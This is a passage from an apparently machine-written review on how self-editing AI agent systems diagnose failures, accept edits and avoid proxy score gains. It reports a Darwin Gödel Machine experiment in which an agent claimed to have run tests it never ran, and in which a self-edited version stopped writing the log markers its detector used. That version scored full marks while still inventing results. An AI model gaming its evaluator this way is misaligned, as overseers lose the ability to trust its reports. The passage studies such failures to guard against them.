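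Many failures could not be repaired, whatever the diagnosis. In 59.7% of the comparisons, none of the changes the researchers tried led to success. One small model answered only 5.0% of a set of factual questions correctly. No rewording of its instructions would have supplied the missing facts, and a skill built from facts in its own training examples raised its accuracy only to 6.3%. When the model could request passages from outside sources, it reached 60.0%.

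Returning an error to the agent didn't guarantee a repair. On programming tasks, the harness reported an error in 70 to 76% of the small model's runs, but the model repaired at most 2% of these because the test results gave little indication of what to change. On spreadsheet tasks, the model fixed about two-thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct spreadsheet. Some errors gave no signal. One agent made a payment without meeting a required condition, and the payment went through normally, so a harness that reported errors had nothing to report. A skill that told the agent to check the condition first prevented this error.

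Jin and colleagues also tried to choose a change for each task automatically. Their system predicted the kind of failure and picked the matching change. It succeeded on 40.1% of tasks, compared with 45.3% for one fixed combination of skill and harness. Choosing once for a whole benchmark worked better. They ran a small and a large model on 20 sample tasks and switched to the large one only if it did better on the sample. This scored 57.4 and cost 36% less than always using the large model, which scored 53.5.

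### When localization pays

Localization is most likely to improve repair when many failures share a cause. The number of correct answers an edit breaks doesn't depend on how many failures it repairs, so breakage that would outweigh one repaired question can still leave a net gain if the edit repairs 18. DAAF's high recovery rate fits this pattern, since a single replacement accounted for most of the recoveries. Correctly diagnosing one failure doesn't show that other failures share its cause, which is another reason to compare diagnoses over many runs before editing.

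The editor must also be able to change the cause. If it can only reword a prompt, it can't fix a failure caused by missing facts. It then has to identify the right change, and the misread rule about writing numbers in words shows that it can fail to do so even after finding the right place.

Finally, better localization helps repair only if the editor has trouble finding the fault by itself. Strong coding agents gained almost nothing from a list of locations because they soon reached the right file anyway. Weaker agents and agents working from reports with few clues gained more. If the editor can easily test many edits, trial and error may make up for a poor diagnosis, as it did in the eight-step loops.

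The shop's routing rule is a shared cause that the editor can change, but it is less clear whether the editor would find the rule on its own. With only four agents, the editor could read every prompt quickly, so a localizer would save little searching. However, the editor might overlook the rule unless the diagnosis also explained why the archive was the wrong choice.

All of these experiments tested single agents. In a team, the symptom can appear in a different agent from the one at fault, which could make a correct diagnosis more useful than it was for the coding agents. AgenTracer's advice improved the next attempts of three teams, but that experiment did not change the teams' prompts or tools.

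## Score gains that leave the fault in place

Most self-editing systems keep an edit if the score goes up, but the score can go up while the fault that prompted the edit remains. Let S be the score on the tasks that the evaluator uses to accept or reject edits, and let h be the share of fresh tasks that fail because of the fault. An edit is a proxy improvement if S rises while h stays about the same. Such an edit may still bring a real gain on something unrelated to the fault.

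Three other outcomes can look the same at first. In a partial repair, the shop's editor might point the router at the current policies for electronics but leave the rule wrong for clothes. In a workaround, the checker might look up every deadline in the current policy, so the faulty rule no longer leads to wrong replies. In a lucky run, the router happens not to follow its faulty rule while the evaluator tests an edit that does nothing.

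| Outcome | Score on the same tasks, run again | Fresh tasks that trigger the fault | Faulty component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial repair | Gain remains | Some now pass | Partly corrected |
| Workaround | Gain remains | Most now pass | Unchanged |
| Lucky run | Gain disappears | Fail as before | Unchanged |
| Proxy improvement | Gain may remain | Fail as before | Unchanged |

A lucky run turns into a proxy improvement when the system keeps an edit because of it.

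### One refund period for everything

Suppose the shop's editor reads the headphones failure, attributes it to the writer, and adds a line to the writer's prompt saying that customers can return any purchase within 30 days. Suppose also that the checker accepts this as store policy. Of the 18 test questions that fail because of the archive rule, ten concern products with a 30-day limit, and these now pass. Four questions about products with other limits, which the writer used to answer correctly from the current policy, now fail. The score rises from 70 to 76, and the evaluator keeps the edit.

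The shop then tries 100 fresh questions, which include another 18 failures caused by the archive rule. Fewer of these customers ask about products with a 30-day limit. The edit repairs two of those failures but breaks six correct answers, for a net loss of four. The router's rule hasn't changed, and 16 of the 18 questions still fail.

The edit also makes the next diagnosis harder. Before the edit, the archive lookup occurred in 18 of the 30 failing runs on the test set and in no passing run. Its Ochiai score was 18 / √(30 × 18) = 0.77, above the writer's 0.55. After the edit, it occurs in 8 of 24 failing runs and in 10 passing ones, so its score is 8 / √(24 × 18) = 0.38, while the writer's is 0.49. The counting method now ranks the writer above the archive lookup, although the rule behind that lookup is as faulty as before. The writer does cause four of the remaining failures, so the next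 editor may well work on the writer.

A judge that reads single traces would also have trouble locating the fault. In the failed runs, the deadline the writer states no longer matches the page it was given, so the writer appears to have invented it. An editor that reads only failures will miss the clearest evidence against the router, which is in the ten runs that now pass.

### Patches that fit the tests

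Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem before the field adopted language models. Their tools generated many candidate patches for a faulty program and kept one that passed all the available tests. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested two such tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 998 buggy homework programs from a beginners' programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's description, and a program generated most of the other to cover every branch of a model solution.

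Both tools used the instructor's tests to build their patches and required each patch to pass all of them. The median patch passed only 75% of the independent tests. When a program already passed most tests, as the shop's team does, both tools were more likely to make it worse than better. The students also overfitted to the tests, and the tools did no worse than the students.

Better test coverage reduced the problem in that study. The later *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) found a trend in the opposite direction, though the effect was extremely small, so broad coverage does not guarantee that the problem will shrink. It also found that patches typically broke more functions than they repaired. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites overfitting rates of 92 to 98% for three older techniques, meaning that nearly all of their patches that passed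 the tests were bad.

Repair with language models has lower rates of wrong patches that pass the tests, but they still occur. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes two studies of the benchmark SWE-bench. One found that 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. The other found that 12.75% of one agent's patches were wrong but passed.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies the closest parallel to a self-editing loop, because a model also wrote the tests. One system wrote a patch for each of 449 bugs, and another wrote a test from the bug report. If the patch failed the test, the model revised the patch or the test, up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which neither system had seen.

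With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test before any revision, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. Revision got another 22 to pass the generated test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. The other eight passed both, but one was for a bug that already had a correct patch, and revision broke two other correct patches. The real gain was therefore five repairs, though an evaluator using only the generated tests would have counted 22. Even when Ahmed and colleagues let the model see the developers' tests for the bug, 5.8% of the patches that passed them broke something else.

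### The best of ten worthless edits

The line about 30 days affected the results on the test questions. An edit that has no effect can also get the highest score, because scores vary from one test to the next. Suppose repeated tests of the unchanged shop team give scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. This would happen if each of 36 questions had a 50% chance of passing and the other 64 always gave the same result, since √(36 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.

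The editor now proposes ten edits that change nothing, and the evaluator tests each one once. The expected lead of the best one over the team's true score is

lead = σ × m(n)

where σ is the standard deviation and m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten edits m is about 1.54, so the best one looks 3 × 1.54 = 4.6 points better. With two edits the expected lead is 1.7 points, and with a hundred it is 7.5. There is also a 21% chance that the best of ten worthless edits looks at least 6 points better, which was enough for the shop to keep the line about 30 days.

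Statisticians call this bias the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses the second name for it in systems that edit themselves. The bias disappears if the evaluator tests the winner again and uses only the new score, which will show no gain on average. Averaging eight tests of every edit also reduces it, lowering the standard deviation to 3/√8, or about 1.1 points, and the expected lead to 1.6 points.

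A lucky score can do further damage if the system stores it. Say the team's true score is still 70 but the record shows 74.6. The editor then finds an edit that truly raises the score by 3 points. A single test of this edit will score below the record about 70% of the time, so the evaluator will probably reject the edit.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) measured how much of the gain in such loops remains under more careful testing. The researchers ran two methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, eight times each on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Each method had tested every new version once per task. When the researchers retested every version on the same tasks, with eight attempts at each, they did not find the recorded improvement in the agents' actual ability. Individual selection steps picked the better version about as often as random selection would.

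Selection can work when the differences between edits are large enough to detect. *Scale and Selection* (2026) compared two policies for keeping edits to an agent that controls a simulated robot. When the system accepted every edit, the score with 100 training tasks per round rose from 42% to 47%, then fell to 38% after ten rounds. With five tasks per round, it fell from 40% to zero. When the system kept an edit only if it beat the current best, it rejected 22 of 30 edits in the 100-task runs, and the final version solved 67% of held-out tasks, up from 51%. Most edits would have been useless or harmful, so discarding them helped. But a filter that discards bad edits can raise the score whether or not the editor correctly diagnosed any of the failures.

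### What lifted the Darwin Gödel Machine

It is hard to rule out that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, raised its score while leaving faults in place. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. A reasoning model usually reads the log of one of that agent's failures and proposes a change, and the agent then edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent.

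The improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a multi-language programming benchmark that the run had never used, while the first agent solved 14.2%. The best agent also did better than the first when the researchers replaced the underlying model.

It is less clear that the diagnoses contributed much to the score gains. The system randomly chooses which failure to show the reasoning model, so Rong He, in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, could use the public logs to test whether edits repaired that failure more often than others. Of 145 suitable edits across six runs, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice of failure had made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3% for those failures and 11.6% for the agents' other failures, with a 95% confidence interval for the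 difference of −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. The test had a 96% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage and a 72% chance of detecting a 6-point advantage, so it could have missed a small effect.

The system's design helps explain this result. The reasoning model was instructed not to tailor its proposal to the failed task, and the agent that carried out the proposal was never shown the failure. Early in one run, three different failures all led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. This change would probably help any coding agent, whatever went wrong in the three tasks. An edit may also correct one of several faults behind a failure without making the task pass, so a task that still fails doesn't prove the diagnosis was wrong.

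In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change in score was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Rong He simulated the runs with edits whose true effects averaged zero, using the system's rules for choosing parents and admitting new agents to the archive. The table compares the highest score in each real run with the highest scores in 2,000 simulated runs.

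| Run | Real run | Median simulated run | Middle 90% of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| The first agent edits all the others | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive, the newest agent is always the parent | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Unlike the ten worthless edits in the shop, each simulated edit in the first two runs had a real effect, good or bad. These effects had a standard deviation of about 6 points, and selection kept the good edits. The resulting gains would appear again in a second test, which is consistent with the success on Polyglot.

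The simulation shows that selecting among edits whose average value is zero is enough to produce the observed rise, but it doesn't prove that the rise happened this way. Rong He took the effect sizes and the noise from the same runs that the simulation was meant to match, and a range of 37 to 65% would have fitted many outcomes. The match in the last row is even weaker evidence, because the simulated edits in that run had no real effect, so the score could hardly have moved.

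Self-editing did seem to produce working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced one when the agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. That leaves more candidates to select from, even if none of them repairs the right fault.

### Components that cover for each other

In the shop, the new line has the writer supply a deadline that the writer should have taken from the searcher's page. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) call this role drift in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, meaning that a component stops doing its assigned job while the system's final accuracy stays the same or rises. They produced role drift in two small systems by using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

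In one system, a model splits a hard question into simpler ones, and a much weaker model answers them. Training raised accuracy by 31 percentage points, to 55%. But the share of sub-questions that already contained the final answer rose from 14% to 60%, so the weaker model often only had to copy it. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty that preserved the effect of the first model's role instructions on its output. Accuracy rose by only 5.7 points. Averaged over three training runs, 86% of the original gain disappeared.

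That percentage depends on the penalty's strength, and a penalty could also block some legitimate learning. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 35% with the strongest penalty, about five points higher than in the main experiment.

The other system is more like the shop's. A model called the reader answers yes-or-no questions from a passage that a search tool has found. To test whether the reader used the passage, Cao and colleagues replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. The reader gave the answer that fitted the new passage 86% of the time before training and 54% afterward. A reader that ignored the passage would have scored about 51%. Accuracy on the normal questions rose over the same training. A reader like this does well until the documents change. If the shop extended its limit to 45 days, its writer would keep promising 30, even if the router always found the right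 page.

Cao and colleagues' results show that a reward for the final answer does not discourage role drift. They changed the models' weights and not the prompts, so their results can't show how often a prompt editor causes such drift.

When one component compensates for another's fault, the correct repair can look useless. Suppose a second editor finds the archive rule and points the router at the current policies. Before the edit to the writer, this repair would have raised the shop's score by 18. Now ten of those 18 questions already pass. The other eight concern products with different limits, and the writer will answer "30 days" whatever page it gets, so the score stays at 76. Removing the writer's line without correcting the router would lower the score to 70. An evaluator that accepts only gains will therefore reject each edit on its own, although making both would raise the score to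 88.

A correct repair can even lower the score. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a self-defeating improvement in *Fixes That Fail*. It happens when replacing one model in a system with a better one makes a model that depends on it perform worse, even after developers retrain the dependent models. In their main example, one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and a second uses the estimates to detect cars. A better distance model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the car detector's precision score fell from 39.9 to 38.8. The new distance model was more accurate for nearby points but less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were far away.

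Wu and colleagues also describe two models whose errors cancel out, so correcting one exposes the other. The shop would have this problem if its editor had told the writer to subtract 30 days from every period it reads. The headphones reply would then be right as long as the router kept choosing the archive, but correcting the router would make it wrong.

Systems that edit themselves can build up such dependencies quickly. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes one that learns to recognize faked medical images. In its tenth round, it accepted seven changes at once, each safe by itself. Together they reversed the balance between its two kinds of error, and it then recognized 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of editing did not undo the damage.

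### When an edit changes the measurement

An edit can also raise the score by interfering with the evaluator's measurement. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their agent sometimes reported that it had run a set of tests and passed them all, when it had not run anything. They asked the system to edit itself until the false reports stopped.

To score each version, the software added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the agent's own text, it was imitating a tool call. The highest possible score was 2.0. One version reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as detecting invented tool results and removing them from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two edits, but it had stopped writing the markers, even though its instructions told it to leave them alone. The detector then had nothing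 to find, and the agent could go on inventing results.

Retesting that version, even on held-out tasks, would not have exposed the problem, because the detector would have given it full marks every time. The researchers had to look at what the edit did. They had hidden the scoring code from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agent could see the code. Hiding it wasn't enough here, because the score still depended on a log that the agent could change.

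An editor could do this unintentionally, by removing the markers while tidying up the log format, and an evaluator that looks only at the score would rank the result above the version that scored 1.67.

### Four records for each edit

A single score can't separate these cases, but four separate records can reveal most of them: whether the edit repaired its target (the failure that prompted it), how many related failures it repaired (those with the same suspected cause), breakage, and the net change on held-out tasks. The next table shows what these records would look like for five edits in the shop, with everything except the target measured on the 100 fresh questions.

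| Edit | Target | Related failures repaired | Correct answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the routing rule | Repaired | 18 of 18 | 0 of 70 | +18 |
| Have the checker look up every deadline | Repaired | 18 of 18 | 0 of 70 | +18 |
| Tell the writer to promise 30 days | Repaired | 2 of 18 | 6 of 70 | −4 |
| Useless edit with a lucky run | Repaired once | 0 of 18 | 0 of 70 | 0 |
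| Unrelated improvement to the searcher | Not repaired | 0 of 18 | 0 of 70 | +3 |

Repairing the target failure is weak evidence, since four of the five edits do it, one of them by chance recovery. Related failures are more informative, provided they are fresh. On the original test set, the writer's edit also repaired 9 of the other 17 archive failures, which looks respectable. The edit in the last row resembles many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits. It is worth having, but the archive rule still needs fixing, and a team that looked only at the net change might think the problem was solved.

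The first two rows are identical because a complete workaround serves the customer as well as a repair. To tell the workaround from the repair, the shop would have to check which source the router chooses. The difference will matter if somebody later changes the checker.

Rong He recommends similar records and adds practical advice. The system should randomly choose which failure to show the editor, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The editor should not be able to change the agent's answer format. Researchers should report how good the edits were both before and after selection, since a strict evaluator can make a poor editor look good.

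Held-out tasks also have limits. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined automatic improvements to the software around a model and found a quirk shared by the search, validation and test questions. An edit that exploits such a quirk will work just as well on unseen questions. In another of the paper's settings, extra model calls raised scores on both the search and test sets. The held-out score couldn't show whether the edit had improved the agent or only made it use more calls per task, so the records should also include the cost of each run.

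Reusing a held-out set to choose among edits also makes it less reliable. If the shop tests fifty edits on the same 100 fresh questions and keeps the highest-scoring one, it is selecting on noise again, and those questions no longer count as held-out.

The records for a single edit may also be too few to show whether it helps or harms. The writer's edit broke six fresh answers and repaired two, but eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. The shop would need several hundred fresh questions to be reasonably sure that the edit does harm. It needs far fewer to see that the archive rule is still in effect, because 16 of the 18 related failures remain.

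## When a system should leave itself unchanged

Editing the wrong component can turn correct answers into wrong ones and leave the fault in place, so the best response to a failure is sometimes to edit nothing. Abstention means deciding against a lasting edit because the evidence doesn't support one. A system that abstains can still respond to the failure in other ways.

### Choices short of an edit

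The shop could respond to a failed reply in five ways without writing a new edit:

- Retry the run. This is usually enough after a one-off accident, such as a database timeout.
- Gather more evidence. The shop can replay the router's step with a different choice, or check whether other questions about returns fail in the same way.
- Record the case as unresolved. The shop keeps the trace and the name of the suspected component, so that a later failure with the same suspect counts as further evidence.
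- Hand the case to a person. The agents may lack a fact that only the shop's manager knows, such as which of two conflicting policies applies. AskALCF also leaves unknown causes to human reviewers.
- Undo an earlier edit. If the failures began after the editor told the writer to promise 30 days, restoring the old prompt is a more obvious step than adding another instruction.

Undoing an edit also changes the team, so it needs a test too. For example, removing the writer's line would lower the shop's score while the archive rule is still wrong.

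Handing over the repair is also sensible when a bad edit could do serious harm. Yuan and colleagues warn that success in a simulated telecom service doesn't justify unsupervised repair in safety-critical settings, because a change to a shared component may affect many later requests.

### When an edit is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that the editor has the right component, G the number of failed tasks that an edit to that component would repair, b the breakage, and N the number of tasks the team currently gets right. Then

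expected change = p × G − b × N

and the edit is worth making if p is greater than b × N / G.

Suppose that an edit to the routing rule would repair 12 of its 18 failures, because the new wording misses some kinds of question. Suppose also that any edit breaks 5% of the 70 correct answers, or 3.5 on average. An edit is then worth making only if the chance of picking the right prompt is above 3.5 / 12 = 0.29. If each of the four agents has one prompt, an editor that picks at random is right with probability 0.25, and its edit changes the score by 0.25 × 12 − 3.5 = −0.5 on average. The shop should leave the team alone. With a test that identifies the right prompt 80% of the time, the edit adds an average of 0.8 × 12 − 3.5 = 6.1 correct answers. Without the test, the best choice was to do nothing, so the test is worth 6.1 correct answers per 100 questions, minus the cost of running it.

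The rule also measures the advantage of a shared cause. For one of the shop's 12 scattered failures, G is 1 and the threshold is 3.5. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if edits break this much, even an editor that is certain of the cause should not make a lasting edit for that failure. If the edit to the routing rule repaired all 18 failures, the threshold would fall to 0.19, and even the random guess would be worth making.

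The rule depends on several assumptions:

- A wrong edit repairs nothing. This makes the rule too strict for a team with poor prompts, where general advice can help whatever the diagnosis.
- The right edit breaks as much as a wrong one. If only wrong edits did harm, the condition would be p × 12 > (1 − p) × 3.5, the threshold would be 0.23, and the random guess would gain 0.4 tasks.
- A newly broken answer costs the same as a failure that remains. If it costs twice as much, the threshold is 0.58.
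- An editor with the right component writes a good edit. If it manages this only half the time, the edit based on the 80% test is worth 0.4 × 12 − 3.5 = 1.3 tasks instead of 6.1.
- The edit is permanent, and the test questions resemble future ones.

The breakage rate may also be higher than 5%. In Rong He's first study, where the instructions contained planted faults, each edit broke 11 of 96 correct answers on average. At that rate, the shop's threshold would be 0.67.

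### DAAF's three outcomes

DAAF, the method by Yuan and colleagues that predicts the effects of prepared replacements, can end a diagnosis in three ways:

1. No change. A detector looks for errors and repeated tool calls in the trace, complaints from the customer, and disagreement between repeated runs. It combines whatever signals it has into a score between 0 and 1. Below 0.7449, the system leaves the agent alone.
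2. Unresolved. If the score is high enough, a second model predicts how much each replacement would change the chance of success. If no replacement is predicted to add more than 0.01, or one percentage point, the system makes no edit.
3. Repair. Otherwise, the system makes the replacement with the largest predicted gain.

The rule sets a low threshold for making a repair and doesn't account for harm to other tasks. This mattered less in the experiment than it would in the shop, because DAAF diagnosed each task separately and tested the chosen edit on that task.

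The unchanged agent passed 31 of the 114 test tasks. After DAAF's decisions, an average of one of those 31 tasks failed (3.23%). When a model read the trace and chose an edit directly, six failed (19.35%). The paper's other figures suggest that this difference has an explanation other than DAAF being better at leaving working runs alone.

When rerun on all the tasks, the unchanged agent succeeded on 28.66%, or about 33 tasks. It had failed about 10 of these before, so it repeated only 23 of its 31 earlier successes. The other eight, or 27%, failed without any edit. The 19.35% may therefore be mostly due to chance.

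DAAF scored 68.02% on detection and diagnosis combined. This score is twice the number of correct diagnoses divided by the sum of flagged runs and failed runs. With 67 correct diagnoses and 83 failures, 134 / (flagged + 83) = 0.6802, so the detector flagged all 114 runs, and DAAF apparently never chose "no change" in this test. Its low breakage probably came from the replacements, since the support workflow that fixed so many failed tasks could also have made the agent more reliable on tasks it already passed.

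The detector was weak. Given one failed and one successful run, it scored the failed one higher 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Detection alone also failed to protect working runs. Yuan and colleagues tested a version that wasn't trained on replacement effects. It repaired fewer failures than an unchanged rerun, and 24.73% of the earlier successes failed, close to the rate for the rerun. Adding the detector to the model that chose edits directly didn't improve recovery, which fell from 35.74% to 33.73%.

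Measuring breakage therefore requires the same control as a replay test. A team should rerun its passing tasks both with and without the edit, and count only the difference in failures.

### Waiting for more cases

The system in *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) delays edits to itself because one failure doesn't show that others share its cause. It answers questions in a live sports product and revises its own main prompt and its skills, which are written procedures for particular kinds of question. After a failure, a model proposes a change and names the part it would affect. The system groups similar proposals over time and makes an edit only when enough distinct cases support a group. The other groups stay pending and expire if they wait too long or their target becomes obsolete.

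The main prompt affects every answer, so a change to it also needs evidence from several types of question. In one case, the agent had cited statistics it hadn't looked up when comparing two basketball players, denied without evidence that a player had traveled with his team, and named defenders that no source mentioned. The prompt allowed it to skip the search when it believed it knew the answer. The edit required it to search first and to admit what it couldn't find, and the average score on held-out questions rose from 65.31 to 71.10.

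Some failures never trigger an edit, however often they occur. These include cases where the agent ignored a rule it already had, the data doesn't exist, or the evaluator's verdict contradicts the evidence. Chen and colleagues would address ignored rules by training the model or restricting what it can do.

If the shop required five cases of the same fault before starting a repair, the archive rule would meet that threshold after about 28 questions, since it causes 18 failures in every 100. The scattered failures would not meet it. The shop would send five wrong replies before the repair began, which is tolerable when they concern a return deadline. If a fault exposed customers' card numbers, however, one case would be enough reason to stop the system and call a person.

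### Testing before keeping

Once the sports system has written an edit, another model reviews it, and the system compares the new version with the old one on target cases and on unrelated tasks. It then tests all passing edits together on held-out questions. If the gain is within the evaluator's normal variation, the system treats the result as a tie and keeps the old version.

An edit that only simplifies the system replaces the current version unless it lowers the score by more than the normal variation. If such edits also had to raise the score, the system would keep nearly every instruction it ever added, because removing redundant text rarely raises a score. The overall score rose by 10.8 points over 30 rounds of editing, but that figure covers the whole process and doesn't measure how much any one gate contributed.

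*DynaHarness* (2026), a system that revises a robot's skills, compares the old and new versions from identical starting positions, so an easier start can't make an edit look good. It accepts the new version only if that version succeeds at least as often overall, causes no more failures in the software around the robot's basic control model, and loses no successes on tasks that the basic model already performs.

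One edit passed this comparison, but in the full evaluation it caused the robot to lose 79 successes in 100 attempts across five stove tasks. Removing the edit restored them. A comparison limited to the tasks that motivated an edit can miss most of what the edit breaks.

A good acceptance test lowers the confidence an editor needs, because the team soon discards most of its wrong edits. Suppose the shop's test rejects 80% of wrong edits and none of the right ones. An edit is then worth trying if

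p × (12 − 3.5) > (1 − p) × 0.2 × 3.5

which holds for any p above 0.08. The random guess among four prompts would now be worth trying, at least if the test costs little.

### Declining a bug or rejecting a patch

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of restraint before and after an edit, using an agent that repairs ordinary bugs in Google's code. Developers review the agent's patches, so every bad patch wastes their time. The agent made 20 attempts at each of 174 human-reported bugs.

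Before the agent starts, a small model estimates the chance of success from the bug report alone. The model's instructions list signs of a promising report, such as a clear problem, a precise location and a simple local fix. The agent skips any bug with an estimate below 0.5.

After a repair attempt, the system discards patches that break the build or fail existing tests. A larger model then uses the report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should do, and scores each remaining patch against that description. The stricter settings keep only the patches with the highest scores.

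| Filter | Bugs left | Success on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% |
| Also reject patches judged wrong | 33 | 29% |
| Skip bugs and keep the top quarter of patches | 25 | 35% |
| Skip bugs and keep the top tenth of patches | 12 | 53% |

The developers see much better patches, but for far fewer bugs. The published percentages imply that the agent could repair about 47 of the 174 bugs within 20 attempts, but that only about 17 of those 47 got past the first filter. The system therefore gave up about 30 bugs it could have repaired. Rejecting patches also lost some correct repairs. When used without the first filter, its three settings lowered the share of bugs with a correct and accepted patch on the first try by 2, 4 and 7 percentage points.

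The judge also accepted fewer bad patches when it was more independent of the agent. A version that read the agent's whole record of its work, without first describing a correct fix, accepted 64% of the bad patches, compared with 28% for the version that wrote the description. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that a model looking at a finished patch is easily persuaded that it works. This might explain why skipping bugs before attempting a fix helps, even though the judge reads the same bug report. A team that edits itself could likewise decide whether a failure warrants an edit before its editor writes one.

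A model's opinion was less useful when a real test was available. For 50 bugs with a test that reproduced the problem, a patch that passed was correct about half the time, and the strictest setting raised this to 62%. Developers who instead looked at four passing patches would find a correct one for 74% of the bugs.

### Edits that the team can take back

A wrong edit does less damage if the team can reverse it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit only if it has an undo procedure that works from many different starting states.

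If an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the system afterward contains only the number 60, so the procedure has to save the old value before the edit. If no limit existed before, the procedure must delete the setting instead of restoring a number. The final check uses two groups of 20 starting states that the model hasn't seen, and the procedure must succeed in at least 19 of the 20 in each group.

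A model proposed edits for 600 tasks, and 478 of them achieved their purpose. Of those, 197 (41.2%) failed the undo test at first. An evaluator that checked only whether the edits worked would have accepted all 197. Most of the failures were due to a lack of suitable undo operations. When Sah and colleagues added operations for restoring files, network connections and the order of processing steps, the model found a working undo procedure for 180 of the 197 without changing the edits.

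Where possible, saving a copy of the affected settings worked better than using the model's procedures. A test compared the two methods at undoing one edit while keeping other changes. When the other changes affected different parts of the system, the saved copies succeeded in all 300 cases and the model's procedures in 243. When the changes affected the same part, the figures were 159 and 131. Overlapping edits are hard to separate afterward, which is a reason to finish testing one before adding the next.

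Neither method reverses effects outside the system. After deleting the 30-day line from the writer's prompt, the shop would still have to correct its earlier replies or honor the wrong deadlines.

### The cost of doing nothing

These gates delay some useful repairs and prevent others, and the unrepaired faults keep causing failures. A team can also get worse without any edit because its surroundings change. In the sports service that Chen and colleagues studied, weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% over eight weeks under a largely fixed configuration, as users asked different questions and the data changed.

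A system may also stay unchanged because it never notices the failure. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agents that write a program for a task and then let it run without them. The agents improved their programs over several rounds and, in some versions, were also told to write checks on the conditions their rules relied on. The researchers then changed the environment while keeping the task possible, and counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original performance.

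For programs written by the coding agent Codex, the checks missed 52% of failures in the submarine game Seaquest, 55% in the arcade game Kangaroo, 64% in a simulated computing service, and 89% in the simulated apps of AppWorld. They caught all eight failures in the survival game Craftax. The exact percentages are uncertain because few programs outside Seaquest had checks, and five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures.

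When the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 failures that the programs had not reported in Seaquest, all 37 in the computing service and all 55 in AppWorld. Two weaker models usually failed to repair their programs for the computing service, so calling them back would have helped much less.

One Seaquest program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. After a change that made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never had anything to test. Rescues fell to zero, but the check raised no alarm. The shop's checker can miss outdated pages in a similar way.

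A simple alarm that went off when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7 to 9% of the failures in the two arcade games and the computing service. This alarm can't be used where a program can't observe its own success, as in AppWorld. Codex also missed fewer failures when its instructions explained that only a failed check would call it back. The share it missed fell from 69% to 6% in new Seaquest programs and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. With the same explanation, three open models still missed 84 to 100% of failures.

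Cao and colleagues estimated how much silence reduces performance by replaying ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. A value of 1 means the program performed as well as it would have without the change.

| What calls the agent back | Seaquest | Computing service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A general monitor trained on normal runs | 0.81 | 0.83 |
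| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

With the program's own checks in place, a perfect repairer would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in the computing service, because better repair helps little when the checks don't start a repair.

The general monitor reacted to almost any change, including harmless ones. In the two games and the computing service, it raised an alarm in 52 to 69% of the cases where the program still worked. It was still worth having in the computing service. Even with a full day's work deducted for every call, the average value over all 48 changed deployments was 0.81 with the monitor and 0.70 with the program's own checks. The monitor's average stayed higher until the deduction reached 3.7 days of work per call.

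A call starts an investigation, and the agent could run its program in the new environment before settling on a revision. A false alarm therefore does less harm here than in a system that responds to every alarm with an untested edit. A team can use a sensitive alarm to start a diagnosis and still set a strict standard for keeping an edit.

### Alarms when failures are rare

False alarms become a larger problem as a team of agents improves and fails less often. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that compares a model's internal activations with those from successful runs. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flags 10% of successful runs. If 5% of runs fail, 25% of its alarms are real failures, but if 1% fail, only 6% are.

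Both figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. The next table shows 1,000 runs at that detection rate and the shop's 30% failure rate.

| Runs that fail | Real failures flagged | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 190 | 70 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 32 | 95 | 0.25 |
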